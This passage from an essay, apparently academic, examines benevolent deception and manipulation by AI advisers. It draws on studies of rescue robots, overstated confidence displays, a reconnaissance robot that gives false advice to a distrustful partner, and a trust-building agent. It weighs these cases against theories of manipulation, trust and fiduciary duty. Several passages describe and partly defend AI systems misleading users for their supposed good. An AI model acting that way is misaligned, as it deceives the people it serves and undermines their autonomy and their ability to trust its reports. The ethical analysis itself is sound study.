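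In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored cases where designers use deception to good effect. Their definition is looser than the term may suggest because it lets the developer gain too, and a developer who profits from a deception is poorly placed to judge whether it helps the user.

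The roboticists Shim and Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set a stricter limit and would allow robots to deceive only for the benefit of the person deceived. One of their human examples is a German nursing home with a fake bus stop outside. Residents with Alzheimer's disease who wander off to catch a bus home wait there, where they are safer. Shim and Arkin also describe a physical therapy system that showed patients less force than they were using, which led them to push harder.

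*The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a system for deciding when a rescue robot should deceive a victim. The system stores past cases, each recording the victim's condition and surroundings, what the robot did, and a human expert's score, from −3 to 3, for how much that helped. When the robot meets a new victim, the system finds similar cases with good scores and adapts what worked. In the paper's example, a fire, it selects a case in which deceiving a frightened victim with normal vital signs scored 2. The new victim is also frightened but has an abnormal pulse and heartbeat, so a rule makes the robot tell the truth instead. Another rule does the same when the surroundings are very dangerous. These sample rules prevent deception in the gravest situations, where the argument from saving lives ought to be strongest. The system had not yet been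 tried on people.

Shim and Arkin (2016) tested a milder deception in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*. They asked 34 older adults, aged 69 on average, to sort pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot reacted to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture, and in a second round a screen turned green or red. Half the participants got honest feedback. The others also got positive feedback on some wrong answers once they had made more than two mistakes.

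With the robot, the deceived group answered an average of 5.3 questions correctly and the honest group 6.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The deceived group reported significantly less frustration, time pressure and effort. Shim and Arkin think this suggests that false praise made people more engaged. It could equally mean that people who believed they were doing well tried less hard, which would be a poor result in rehabilitation. The evidence supports a gain in comfort but not in performance. When the researchers asked whether a robot may misrepresent information if that helps people, the average answer was 3.24 out of 5, close to undecided. Acceptance rose slightly when they specified a context.

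### The comparison with doctors

Chakraborti and Kambhampati's main comparison is with medicine, which has debated benevolent deception for far longer than robotics has. An ancient text in the Hippocratic tradition tells physicians to conceal most things from patients, because many have got worse after learning their prognosis. The nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the truth to the medicine in a doctor's saddlebag, and held that a patient should get only as much of it as will do good. Like a doctor with a patient, an AI adviser with better sensors and more computing power knows more than its user.

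Support for such concealment has since fallen among both doctors and patients. One reason is that a patient who does not know the truth cannot properly consent to treatment. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court found against a surgeon who had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known.

Placebos are the best medical argument for deception, since a treatment with no active ingredient can relieve symptoms if the patient believes in it. Even so, the ethical guidance that Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite limits placebos to rare cases in which the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for some prescription. Placebos also work only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust will wear away as people learn that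 doctors deceive them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison. Patients temporarily accept an unequal relationship with a doctor because they expect to recover and take charge of their own lives again. People who use an AI adviser at work or at home don't expect the relationship to end in the same way, so an argument that excuses a doctor for misleading a sick patient may not excuse software that someone consults for years.

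### Overstating confidence to improve decisions

The best experimental support for the view comes from a milder form of misreporting. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people answering two-choice questions, such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their response. The "AI" advice was actually the average response of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly accurate. On their own, people were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, yet they changed their response only about half the time after seeing the advice.

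The researchers used these data to train a model that predicts how people react, then searched for the confidence display that would lead to the best final answers. The display could exaggerate the confidence of the advice but could not change the recommended answer. It added a constant to the log-odds, a measure of confidence that is zero at 50%, and multiplied them by a constant factor. Adding 1 without multiplying, for example, would make 60% confidence appear as 80%, and no advice would be shown with less than 73% confidence.

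Vodrahalli and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 American participants for each of four tasks. People who saw the AI's confidence exaggerated ended up more accurate on nearly all of the tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, whose final accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with the exaggerated display. The gain was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries. They agree that their display can mislead users and do not propose it for practical use.

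The gain depends on the advice being better than the person's own judgement. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time, the advice is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38% of questions, with the advice right on 24% and the person right on 14%. If exaggeration makes the person switch to the advice in a further fifth of those disagreements, their accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, disagreements where the advice is right make up 18% of all questions and those where the person is right make up 28%, so the same exaggeration lowers accuracy by 2 points.

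Participants also received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not learn that confident advice was often wrong. By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites several studies in which well-calibrated confidence improved collaboration between people and AI systems. Both findings can be true, because distorted confidence figures can help people who reliably give them too little weight, even though accurate figures help those who know how to use them.

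### Whether the truth would have worked

A consequentialist has to compare a lie with everything else the adviser could have done. In the belief-shaping example, Chakraborti and Kambhampati concede that the team could have communicated the correct information. "I'll take the upper half, you go right" is at least as short as the false report, so limited time doesn't justify the lie.

Their survey also asked participants to rate a short, true alternative to the lie about the door, namely that the left and right blocks do not connect in the upper part of the map. This explanation is accurate, although the planner had not reasoned in those terms. More than half of those who imagined a human teammate approved of it and only 15% objected. Support was higher in the other two groups.

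Defenders can reply that a request, unlike a statement of fact, invites negotiation, which matters when time is short. They can also point to cases where the truth seems only to do harm. Maria will forget whatever the robot tells her about her husband, so the truth may bring new grief each time she asks. The story rules out ignoring her or calling her doctor every time, but the robot could still respond honestly, for example by asking her to talk about him. Guo and colleagues gave the reconnaissance robot even fewer options, letting it choose only between two recommendations, whereas a real robot could also show its partner the scan.

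When decision-makers are biased, the honest alternative to misleading them is to correct the bias. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, answer that attempts to do so have failed in many fields. That is a serious reply where someone has tried the honest method first. In the confidence experiment, however, participants knew how accurate the advice was, but nobody told them how often they were right themselves. That comparison might have persuaded more of them to follow the advice.

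### When the adviser is wrong about what helps

An adviser that misleads someone for their own good has to be right about the facts, what is good for the person and how they will react. The reconnaissance robot's plan to mislead depends heavily on the last of these, because it backfires if the partner merely ignores distrusted advice.

False beliefs can also outlast the purpose they served. A rescuer who wrongly thinks the left door is blocked may avoid it later when it is the nearest way out. If a teammate falsely reports an area as clear and is then injured, the others may not know to search it, and a survivor there could die.

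Defenders reply that honest advisers make mistakes too, and that although uncertainty reduces the expected benefit of a lie, the lie can still be worth telling if the benefit is large enough. Both points are correct, but an honest adviser's mistakes are easier to correct. Someone who has the adviser's real evidence can notice that it conflicts with something they know, such as a noise from behind a wall. A false report makes the adviser's error harder to catch, so an adviser needs more certainty to justify misleading someone than to justify telling the truth.

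### When people find out

Even if each lie has only a 2% chance of being discovered, an adviser that tells 50 of them has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. One user who catches a widely used system lying can also warn the others. Rosero and colleagues expect people to extend their distrust to the developers, and perhaps to robots in general.

Swaminathan and Danks describe a subtler problem, using the example of a surgeon who enjoys interesting operations and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. A diagnostic system trained on accurate results would learn to understate how sick those patients are, to offset her upward adjustment. The surgeon keeps falling short of her own goal and adjusts further, the system compensates more, and eventually she notices. She may then ignore the system altogether, even when it is right.

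Defenders reply that planners should count the harm from lost trust, and that it will sometimes be small. A trapped victim, for example, may never meet the rescue robot again. But as Chakraborti and Kambhampati recognise, most people will deal with the same machines over a long period. The planners in these examples, like the reconnaissance robot's planner, also don't count the harm from being found out.

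### Rules and consent in advance

Rule consequentialists judge each act by the general rule that would have the best results if everyone adopted it, rather than judging lies one at a time. A rule that let advisers mislead whenever they calculated a benefit would have bad results, because people would learn of it and discount everything they heard, including the truth. A rule of honesty with a few narrow exceptions, perhaps for dementia care or for calming someone during a rescue, might have better results than either that rule or a complete ban. This approach answers the worry about cumulative harm, but it would forbid most of what the planners do, since they look for a useful lie in every situation.

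Swaminathan and Danks offer a list of conditions that could serve as such a rule. They hold that developers may build in compensation, even when it is deceptive, if all five are met:

- There is good evidence that the user's own values are harming someone, who may be the user or another person.
- It is reasonable to believe that the person harmed would consent if they knew in advance.
- The goal matters much more, morally, than what the user wants, and is realistically achievable.
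- The system compensates no more than the goal requires.
- The system actively limits the harm that compensating does.

They add that nobody should deceive if there is another way to reach the goal. The reconnaissance robot might pass this test when it uses distrust its partner already has. It would have more trouble passing when it gives bad advice to create distrust, because that goes beyond what the current site requires and harms the relationship.

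The condition about consent is weaker than it looks. In the surgeon's case, the patient is the person harmed, so the patient's imagined agreement counts as permission to deceive the surgeon, who has not agreed to anything. People who think manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their judgement will object even if every patient benefits.

Real consent would be a better defence. People sometimes agree to be misled, as when volunteers join a drug trial knowing they may receive a placebo. A rehabilitation patient could likewise agree to a coach that sometimes exaggerates their progress. The patient would not know when the coach was exaggerating, but would have some say in how it treated them. For a commercial adviser, however, consent would probably mean a clause in the user agreement. Rosero and colleagues describe how private images from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner ended up on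 social media. The people in the images had agreed to the recording but still found the outcome unacceptable.

Swaminathan and Danks rely on imagined consent because asking openly could undo the benefit. Researchers could test whether it would by rerunning the confidence experiment with participants who know that the display exaggerates. If these participants still made better decisions, designers could use the display without deceiving anyone. If the gain vanished, it would have depended on people not knowing, and designers could not obtain informed consent without losing it.

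## The view that manipulation wrongs a person even when it helps

A person who learns that an adviser steered her to a good decision may object even though she lost nothing by it. Many philosophers think she has a real complaint. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone who gives advice addresses another person's judgement, inviting her to weigh what she hears and then decide.
2. A manipulator gets a result by going around that judgement or exploiting its weaknesses.
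3. Whoever does this treats her as something to steer, not as someone who decides.
4. Treating a person that way wrongs her, whether or not she ends up better off.

Manipulative advice therefore wrongs its recipient even when it helps her. Consequentialists can accept the first three premises but reject the last, because they judge acts by their results.

### Why a good result may not be enough

Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, examines lies told to people for their own good. Such a lie involves only two people and the liar means well, so anything wrong with lying as such should show up there. Consequentialists usually explain the presumption against these lies by arguing that people are the best judges of their own good, so a well-meaning liar will probably be mistaken. Korsgaard finds this explanation unstable. If a person's good is a matter of fact that others can establish, there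 should be experts in it, and the person herself will often not be one of them. An expert who lied to her for her own good would then do nothing wrong. Yet people usually resent such a lie when they discover it, and liars often feel guilty even about lies they think were justified.

Korsgaard's alternative comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. On this view, each person has a right to decide what counts as good in her own life because it is her life, however likely she is to decide badly.

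A consequentialist can answer that the guilt is a product of upbringing. People trained to follow a useful general rule against lying would still feel bad in the rare cases where breaking it does good, so the feelings alone can't settle the dispute. But few philosophers accept that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, well-meant manipulation that succeeds would never be even slightly wrong.

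A person's right to decide what is good for them matters even when an adviser shares their goal, as the reconnaissance robot does. A partner who heard the truth could have weighed time against injury for themselves.

### Four accounts of going around someone's judgement

The second premise is vague without an account of what it means to go around a person's judgement. Philosophers have offered several, and the robot is a good test of them because it recommends the worse option while predicting that its partner will probably do the opposite. Most require a manipulator to have intentions, but Michael Klenk's, which treats manipulation as careless influence, does not. We can assume for now that the robot has intentions, as a human scout would.

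In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that matter for her decision. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should fit the facts. To manipulate her is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. Noggle thinks this is wrong because every rational and moral agent aims to reason well and care about the right things, so someone who tries to thwart those aims treats her as less than a person.

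The robot wants its partner to end up in the right state, wearing the gear because the site is dangerous. But it gets them there by hiding an accurate scan and suggesting that it found the opposite. In a footnote, Noggle discusses this kind of case, where one person puts another into a faulty state to bring them to a good one. He still counts it as manipulation. Whether it is permissible depends on how important the good state is, whether it can be reached another way, and how faulty the state in between is.

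Another account treats secrecy as the essential feature of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, their ability to govern their own lives. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as the habit of contradicting a distrusted source. People can't allow for an influence they don't notice. The robot's partner knows that it is trying to influence them, but not that it chose its words to be disbelieved. On this account the robot clearly manipulates its partner, even though the partner benefits.

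Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulators need not bypass or subvert reason, as is commonly thought. A manipulator cares whether a reason will work, not whether it is good, and sometimes a good reason works best. In later work Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The robot fits this description too. The danger inside is a good reason to wear the gear, but the partner wears it because they distrust the robot, and they would reverse its advice just as readily at a safe site.

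On the Kantian account, the test is whether the other person could possibly agree to what is being done to her. Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that she can agree only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. Suppose a friend asks for a loan and falsely promises to repay it. If the lender sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift. She cannot agree to be deceived by the promise, because it deceives only someone who doesn't know it is false. Korsgaard objects that when someone deceives you, "Your reason is worked, like a machine".

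The robot's advice also fails this test. Its plan requires the partner to reject advice they believe the robot means. If the partner knew that the robot was stating the reverse of what it had found, they would instead be reading its words as a code, though they might be happy to do so.

### Cases that divide the accounts

Small changes to the example pull the accounts apart. The table shows how each would probably classify four variants.

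| Case | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Failure to track reasons | Impossible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and partner agree beforehand that it will say the opposite | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Passes the test |
| The robot openly goads its partner, who wears the gear out of spite | Manipulation, if the robot regards spite as out of place | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Passes the test, since the partner knows and can refuse |
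| An adviser gives sound advice for weeks, only to gain trust for a later lie | Disputed | Manipulation | Manipulation | Fails the test |
| A surgeon words a true statistic so as to calm a fear that seems excessive | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the patient does not notice | Manipulation | Fails the test, if the wording works only unnoticed |

The open goading, like nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, is awkward for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because all of these are hard to miss. Supporters of that view can answer that a person who could have resisted an open influence was still in charge and merely acted on a bad reason, while a person who could not resist was coerced. This answer seems inadequate. A fitness app that shows a weeping cartoon animal whenever a user cancels a run hides nothing and forces nobody, but it exploits guilt that the user has no reason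 to feel. Noggle's account explains what is wrong with the app better than an account based on secrecy does.

These accounts can explain some cases in which people manipulate others with true statements. Noggle describes a man who is arguing with his partner about whose family to visit for the holidays. She is worried that her employer may lay people off, and he reminds her of this because anxiety will make her easier to bully. The reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays. In one of Gorin's examples, a very ill ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she then refuses it.

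The weeks of sound advice in the table are also Gorin's example. In his version, the liar has to leave the country before telling the lie, so the listener gets only good advice. Gorin still thinks it reasonable for her to feel manipulated if she later reads about the plot in the liar's diary. He uses the case to argue that manipulation need not lead people away from what they have reason to do. Noggle could reply that the adviser was trying to produce trust that he himself considered misplaced. The fee-seeking agent does the same when it admits it will probably fail so that the user will believe it next time. That admission is true, so someone checking the agent's statements one by one would discover the manipulation only by asking why the agent made it.

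A person who is grateful afterwards is a harder case. Korsgaard argues that the gratitude comes too late, because the person never had the chance to choose. She compares the manipulation to stealing an object that its owner was about to give the thief as a present. The owner may not mind at all, but it is still theft. Likewise, the partner who survives the dangerous site may be glad to be alive without approving of the robot's method.

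Some people would approve of the method too. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against Korsgaard, that some lies to an innocent and generally competent person respect her autonomy. A plausible example is a woman who records a football match and asks her husband not to reveal the score, even if he has to lie. He respects her wishes by lying, although she can't know at the time that he is lying. But this example depends on her having asked beforehand, which the robot's partner never did. Approval given afterwards is weaker evidence, particularly when the adviser has been shaping the person's trust, because that influence may have produced the approval.

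### Whether manipulation takes away autonomy

Sarah Buss has challenged the link between manipulation and autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators do not take away their target's ability to choose, and usually count on her choosing for herself. She also argues that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, which often involves behaviour that people could fairly call manipulative.

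The usual reply to the first point is that false beliefs reduce a person's autonomy, even if she still makes the choice, because they make it harder for her to achieve what she has chosen to pursue. This reply works well for an adviser that serves its operator, but badly for the reconnaissance robot, whose partner is more likely to achieve their goal because of the false recommendation. Buss's point about choice also fits the robot exactly, because its plan relies on the partner making a decision.

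Massimo Renzo's account avoids the difficulty because it need not claim that manipulation leaves people less autonomous overall. In Renzo's view, the target keeps her ability to respond to reasons, but the manipulator uses that ability for his own ends. This holds even when the manipulator wants only what she wants, because he still imposes his aim that she should achieve it, without leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

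Some manipulation may even protect autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably excuse the friend but think an honest approach would have been better. If so, something counted against the manipulation even though it supported her own decision.

Those who hold that manipulation violates autonomy can answer Buss's second point by agreeing that people would accept some forms of manipulation, and saying that those forms are not wrong. Flirting is an example, since both people know roughly what is going on. It is less clear that users of a medical chatbot would agree to let it manipulate them.

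### Nudges and paternalism

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a choice so that people will choose better. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers. Some nudges only make information clearer, but others exploit biases, as when a surgeon chooses the wording that makes an operation sound safer. Nudging is a mild form of paternalism because it aims at people's own good but leaves every option open.

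Some defenders of nudges argue that influence of this kind is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to put one first. If some influence must occur, choosing a helpful one hardly seems manipulative. Critics reply that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

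The critics are right that a deliberate influence isn't excused just because some influence is inevitable, though the subway example does not show which nudges are wrong. That excuse doesn't cover the robot, which had to recommend something but didn't have to recommend what its own evidence was against. An adviser that must list several options could put them in random order rather than choosing an order for its effect.

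Sunstein thinks an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect, and that some manipulative nudges may still be justified. But it is hard to decide how much engagement is sufficient. If a surgeon may engage a patient's judgement less because the operation would save her life, then applying the definition already requires taking a side in the ethical dispute. More recently, Sunstein has proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough.

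Noggle would not call every such nudge manipulation. If the surgeon believes that the patient's fear is out of proportion to the risk, choosing the reassuring wording moves her fear towards the level he thinks is appropriate. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and compares it to describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its due weight. Gorin objects that this overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator believes he is steering someone towards what she has good reason to do. His objection is persuasive for an AI adviser because, under Noggle's definition, an adviser sure enough of its judgement could raise or lower a user's fears to whatever level it thought correct without ever manipulating her.

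Even Noggle's account does not excuse an adviser that exaggerates its confidence so that people will give good advice its proper weight. The final decision may improve, but the adviser improves it by stating a false number, which Noggle counts as manipulation.

An AI adviser can also tailor its influence to each person far more than a cafeteria can. If it models each user, it can choose the words most likely to work on her, and other people may never see them. The cafeteria shows every customer the same shelf, and anyone can look at it and complain.

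### Always wrong, or wrong unless outweighed

People who accept that manipulation wrongs a person can still disagree about whether it is ever right. The strictest view is that it never is, whatever the consequences. Few philosophers hold this view, partly because of cases such as an interrogator who can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it. The more common view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

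Kant famously held that lying is wrong, even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that one of Kant's tests permits this lie. An action passes the test when it would still achieve its purpose if everyone did the same. Most lies fail because people would stop believing them. But a murderer who hides his purpose assumes that the person at the door does not know he is a murderer, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers. The test of possible agreement still forbids the lie. Korsgaard concludes that Kant's ethics describes an ideal for human relations and needs special principles for dealing with evil.

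Her exception gives little help to a benevolent adviser. The murderer gives up his protection by deceiving first, whereas the robot's partner has only been too suspicious of a machine, which is a mistake rather than wrongdoing.

The more likely justification for misleading the partner is the harm it prevents. At a site with a 90% chance of a threat, honest advice to a contrary partner whose trust is 0.3 leaves them facing a threat without gear 63% of the time, and false advice reduces that to 27%. If the robot has no other way to protect them, such a large reduction could outweigh the wrong. If it could show them the scan, the justification fails, because nothing outweighs the wrong of manipulation that an adviser could easily avoid.

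The robot's plan for creating distrust is much harder to defend. With trust at one half, it gains only about 0.7 points, which is equivalent to less than four minutes of the team's time. A consequentialist who has accounted for all the plan's effects would accept any net gain, but someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will want a gain large enough to justify the wrong, and this one is far too small.

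The two positions also differ about what is owed afterwards. Korsgaard observes that people who tell a justified lie may still want to apologise once the need for it has passed. If the wrong was real but outweighed, the robot's partner is owed at least an explanation when the mission ends, but nothing in the robot's objective would lead it to give one.

In some cases there may be no wrong for the benefits to outweigh. A football player who feints does not wrong the defender, because misdirection is part of the game. Gorin describes a doctor who uses the wording of a statistic to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. He thinks this is manipulation but not wrong at all, because the patient cannot respond properly to reasons at the time and the doctor is aiming at what she herself has reason to want. This defence does not clearly extend to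 a contrary partner, who responds to good advice by doing the opposite. Distrusting one source is very different from being unable to reason, and the partner might respond perfectly well to the evidence.

Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts as manipulation much of what people do to put each other at ease, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well. He is probably right if manipulation is defined that broadly. But we still need to explain why the bad cases are bad, and the accounts based on faulty beliefs, secrecy and possible agreement remain the main candidates.

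### Whether the practice could be defended in public

An adviser that decides for itself when a benefit outweighs the wrong is judging its own case. As a check on this, the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed that anyone who wants to deceive should ask whether they could justify the practice openly to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. A town's use of unmarked police cars could pass this test, because drivers can debate and accept the policy in advance even though they won't know which cars are unmarked.

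Kant had a narrower criterion, which Korsgaard applies to the murderer at the door. A plan passes if it would still work had the planner announced it beforehand. The lie to the murderer passes because he would still assume that nobody at the door knew he was a murderer.

The reconnaissance robot shows why the narrower criterion is not enough. Suppose it announces that it tells distrustful partners the opposite of what it finds. A partner who believes the announcement can decode the advice, so the manipulation stops. But a partner who distrusts the robot may also disbelieve the announcement and keep reversing the advice, so the plan would work as well as before. The robot would then pass Kant's criterion because of the same distrust it exploits.

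Bok's version is harder to satisfy because the people affected must find the reasons acceptable. Soldiers discussing the robot before a mission might conceivably agree that it should mislead someone who would otherwise walk unprotected into danger, though they would probably first ask why it could not just show them the scan. It is hard to imagine them agreeing to let it give them bad advice so that they trust it less.

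## The view that an adviser owes loyalty to those who rely on it

Suppose a car buyer tells a dealer that a car is worth $20,000 at most, although she thinks it is worth more. Few people would blame her, because dealers expect buyers to bluff. But if a friend who came along to advise her told her the same thing, knowing it was false, he would be betraying her. Some philosophers and lawyers think the two cases differ because an adviser, unlike an opponent, has encouraged the other person to depend on them and so owes that person loyalty.

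### Trust and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier gave an influential account of this dependence in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Someone who trusts leaves something she values in another person's power and counts on his good will to look after it. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), Baier explained that trust need not begin with a voluntary act, and that the person need not have considered the possibility of betrayal. A user who has drifted into consulting a chatbot about everything may therefore trust it without having chosen to.

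This sense of trust is narrower than Lee and See's. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits, and if he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Philosophers call this mere reliance, because the neighbours were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them.

Trusting someone also involves giving them discretion, since a patient, for example, cannot tell a surgeon how to operate. Baier points out that discretion makes abuse easy to hide, because a surgeon who acts against a patient's interests can pretend to have made an honest mistake. The reconnaissance robot can also hide its abuse, because its deliberately bad advice looks to its partner like the result of a poor scanner.

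Another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, rejected the appeal to good will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that trust differs from reliance because the trusted person has a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, you may come to rely on the leftovers. But he doesn't betray you if he eats everything one day, because he never committed to feeding you.

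Hawley's account suits advice well, because people who give advice normally commit themselves to what they say. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley notes that philosophers with very different theories agree that a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, while someone talking in their sleep does not. A liar breaks that commitment however good his intentions are.

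### Whether trust would survive the truth

Baier thinks some trust does not deserve protection, since conspiracies and exploitation also thrive on trust. Her test is that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on a quality in the other that would weaken if the other learned of this reliance. A marriage fails the test if the husband relies on his wife's fear of him or the wife relies on her husband's gullibility, because people tend to become less afraid or less gullible once they realise that someone is counting on it. Reliance on love or professional pride passes when those qualities survive the discovery, as they usually do.

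The fee-seeking agent that Arghal and colleagues studied fails this test, because its early admission of likely failure wins trust only while the user takes it as a sign of honesty. A chatbot that keeps its subscribers by flattering them also fails if they would leave once they learned why it flatters them. A medical chatbot whose users return because they want to get well would pass, since they would want to get well just as much if they knew the company was counting on it.

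Baier admits that the test has weaknesses. It relies on the fact that people normally resent being used, so a bad relationship with an unusually tolerant person could pass. An adviser that talks to someone every day might even make them that tolerant. It can also be proper for people not to know some things. Citizens, for example, can know that intelligence officers keep secrets from them and still trust them. Finally, examining a healthy relationship can damage it, so it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists.

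### Trusting a machine or the company behind it

These accounts apply directly to an AI adviser only if software can have good will or make a commitment. Donati (2024) reports in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* that the prevailing view among philosophers is that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because only moral agents can be trustworthy. A smaller group adapts theories of trust to fit machines. Donati criticises both groups for leaving morality out of relationships between people and machines, but does not settle what a better account would be.

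On most accounts of trust, as Hawley puts it, it is "always a mistake to trust a tent, a trout, or a turkey". If a tent leaks, the camper should not resent the tent, but she might resent the person who promised to mend it. If these accounts are right, a user who feels betrayed by a chatbot's misleading advice is wrong to blame the chatbot, but may have a complaint against the company that offered it as an adviser.

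It is also uncertain whether people can trust a company in the full sense. Baier included firms among those we trust, but according to Hawley, Baier later held that her account does not easily cover organisations. Hawley argues that we would lose little by judging organisations only on their reliability. In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes trust between people from social trust, which is about reliability and predictability. He warns that the companies controlling AI will exploit people's confusion between the two.

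Whether an adviser is reliable depends partly on whose interests its advice serves. The reconnaissance robot reliably pursues the goal its designers gave it, and a shopping assistant may just as reliably earn commissions. A user needs a company that reliably gives honest advice. If the company is honest only because it fears a fine, she gets the same advice as she would from a company that cared about her. But if it misleads her, having predicted that it would be honest doesn't give her grounds for complaint unless the company also owed her honesty.

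### Lies where someone has invited trust

Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* that a speaker owes honesty to people whose trust he has invited. They hold that a lie is wrong when the conventions of the situation let the hearer reasonably think that the speaker has invited her to trust him not to lie.

In their example, a used-car dealer says that nobody in the area can buy a certain car for less than $25,000, and offers it for $24,500. The customer falsely replies that her budget is $20,000. Neither does wrong, because both treat such figures as opening moves. But the dealer would do wrong by falsely saying that mechanics had recently certified the airbags, because buyers do not expect bluffing about safety.

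Kim and colleagues support this distinction with more general principles. Bluffing about price meets three conditions: it would still work if everyone did it, both sides know and in effect accept the risk, and both tend to gain. Lying about safety fails the first two, even when it does some good overall. A dealer who never bluffs can also do badly. If he truthfully says he cannot go below $32,000, the customer may take this for a bluff, offer $26,000 and leave feeling slighted.

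The conventions for chatbots are less settled. People may believe everything a negotiating chatbot tells them, including what it says about price, and it has no facial expressions that could reveal a bluff. Customs also differ between countries. Kim and colleagues think a bluff about price that is acceptable in the United States could be wrong in Scandinavia, where negotiators may expect each other to disclose their position fully.

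They also model a seller's incentive to exaggerate. The more weight customers give the chatbot's word, the more the company gains from each exaggeration. It profits by exaggerating more until the added cost to its reputation equals the added gain. Suppose that overstating a car's value by L thousand dollars costs the company L²/4 thousand dollars in lost reputation. If customers rely entirely on the chatbot's word, the most profitable exaggeration is $2,000. If they give it a quarter of that weight, the figure is $500. As with other biased advice, the exaggeration misleads only customers who do not allow for it.

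A company that presents a chatbot as a helpful assistant invites people to trust almost everything the chatbot says. Users do not think they are negotiating with the chatbot, so if it makes a false claim about which mortgage is cheapest, that claim is like the dealer's claim about the airbags.

An invitation to trust matters even when someone declines it. The reconnaissance robot's partner does not trust the robot, so on Baier's account there may be no trust to betray. But the designers built the robot to advise people on what it finds, and its partner could reasonably expect sincere advice. The argument therefore counts against the robot's false advice even though the partner never believed that advice.

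One difficulty is that conventions can get worse. If chatbots misled people often enough, people could no longer reasonably think that they invited trust, and by this argument their lies would stop being wrong. A company might try to get the same result at once by stating in its terms of service that the assistant may mislead. The best reply is that a company cannot use small print to withdraw an invitation to trust that its product renews in every conversation. The law applies a similar principle to people in positions of trust.

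### The duties of a fiduciary

Trustees, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries. They exercise judgement over things that matter greatly to other people, who cannot easily check what they do. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains that a relationship outside these roles can also become fiduciary if one party undertakes to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on that. The undertaking can be implicit, and it typically binds under fiduciary doctrine even if a contract disclaims it.

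Lange argues that AI developers make such an undertaking when they design assistants to seem attentive to users and concerned for them. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is meant for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot about themselves, and is designed for long-term use. A tool that someone uses once may not involve one, but a general-purpose assistant that someone has confided in for months probably does.

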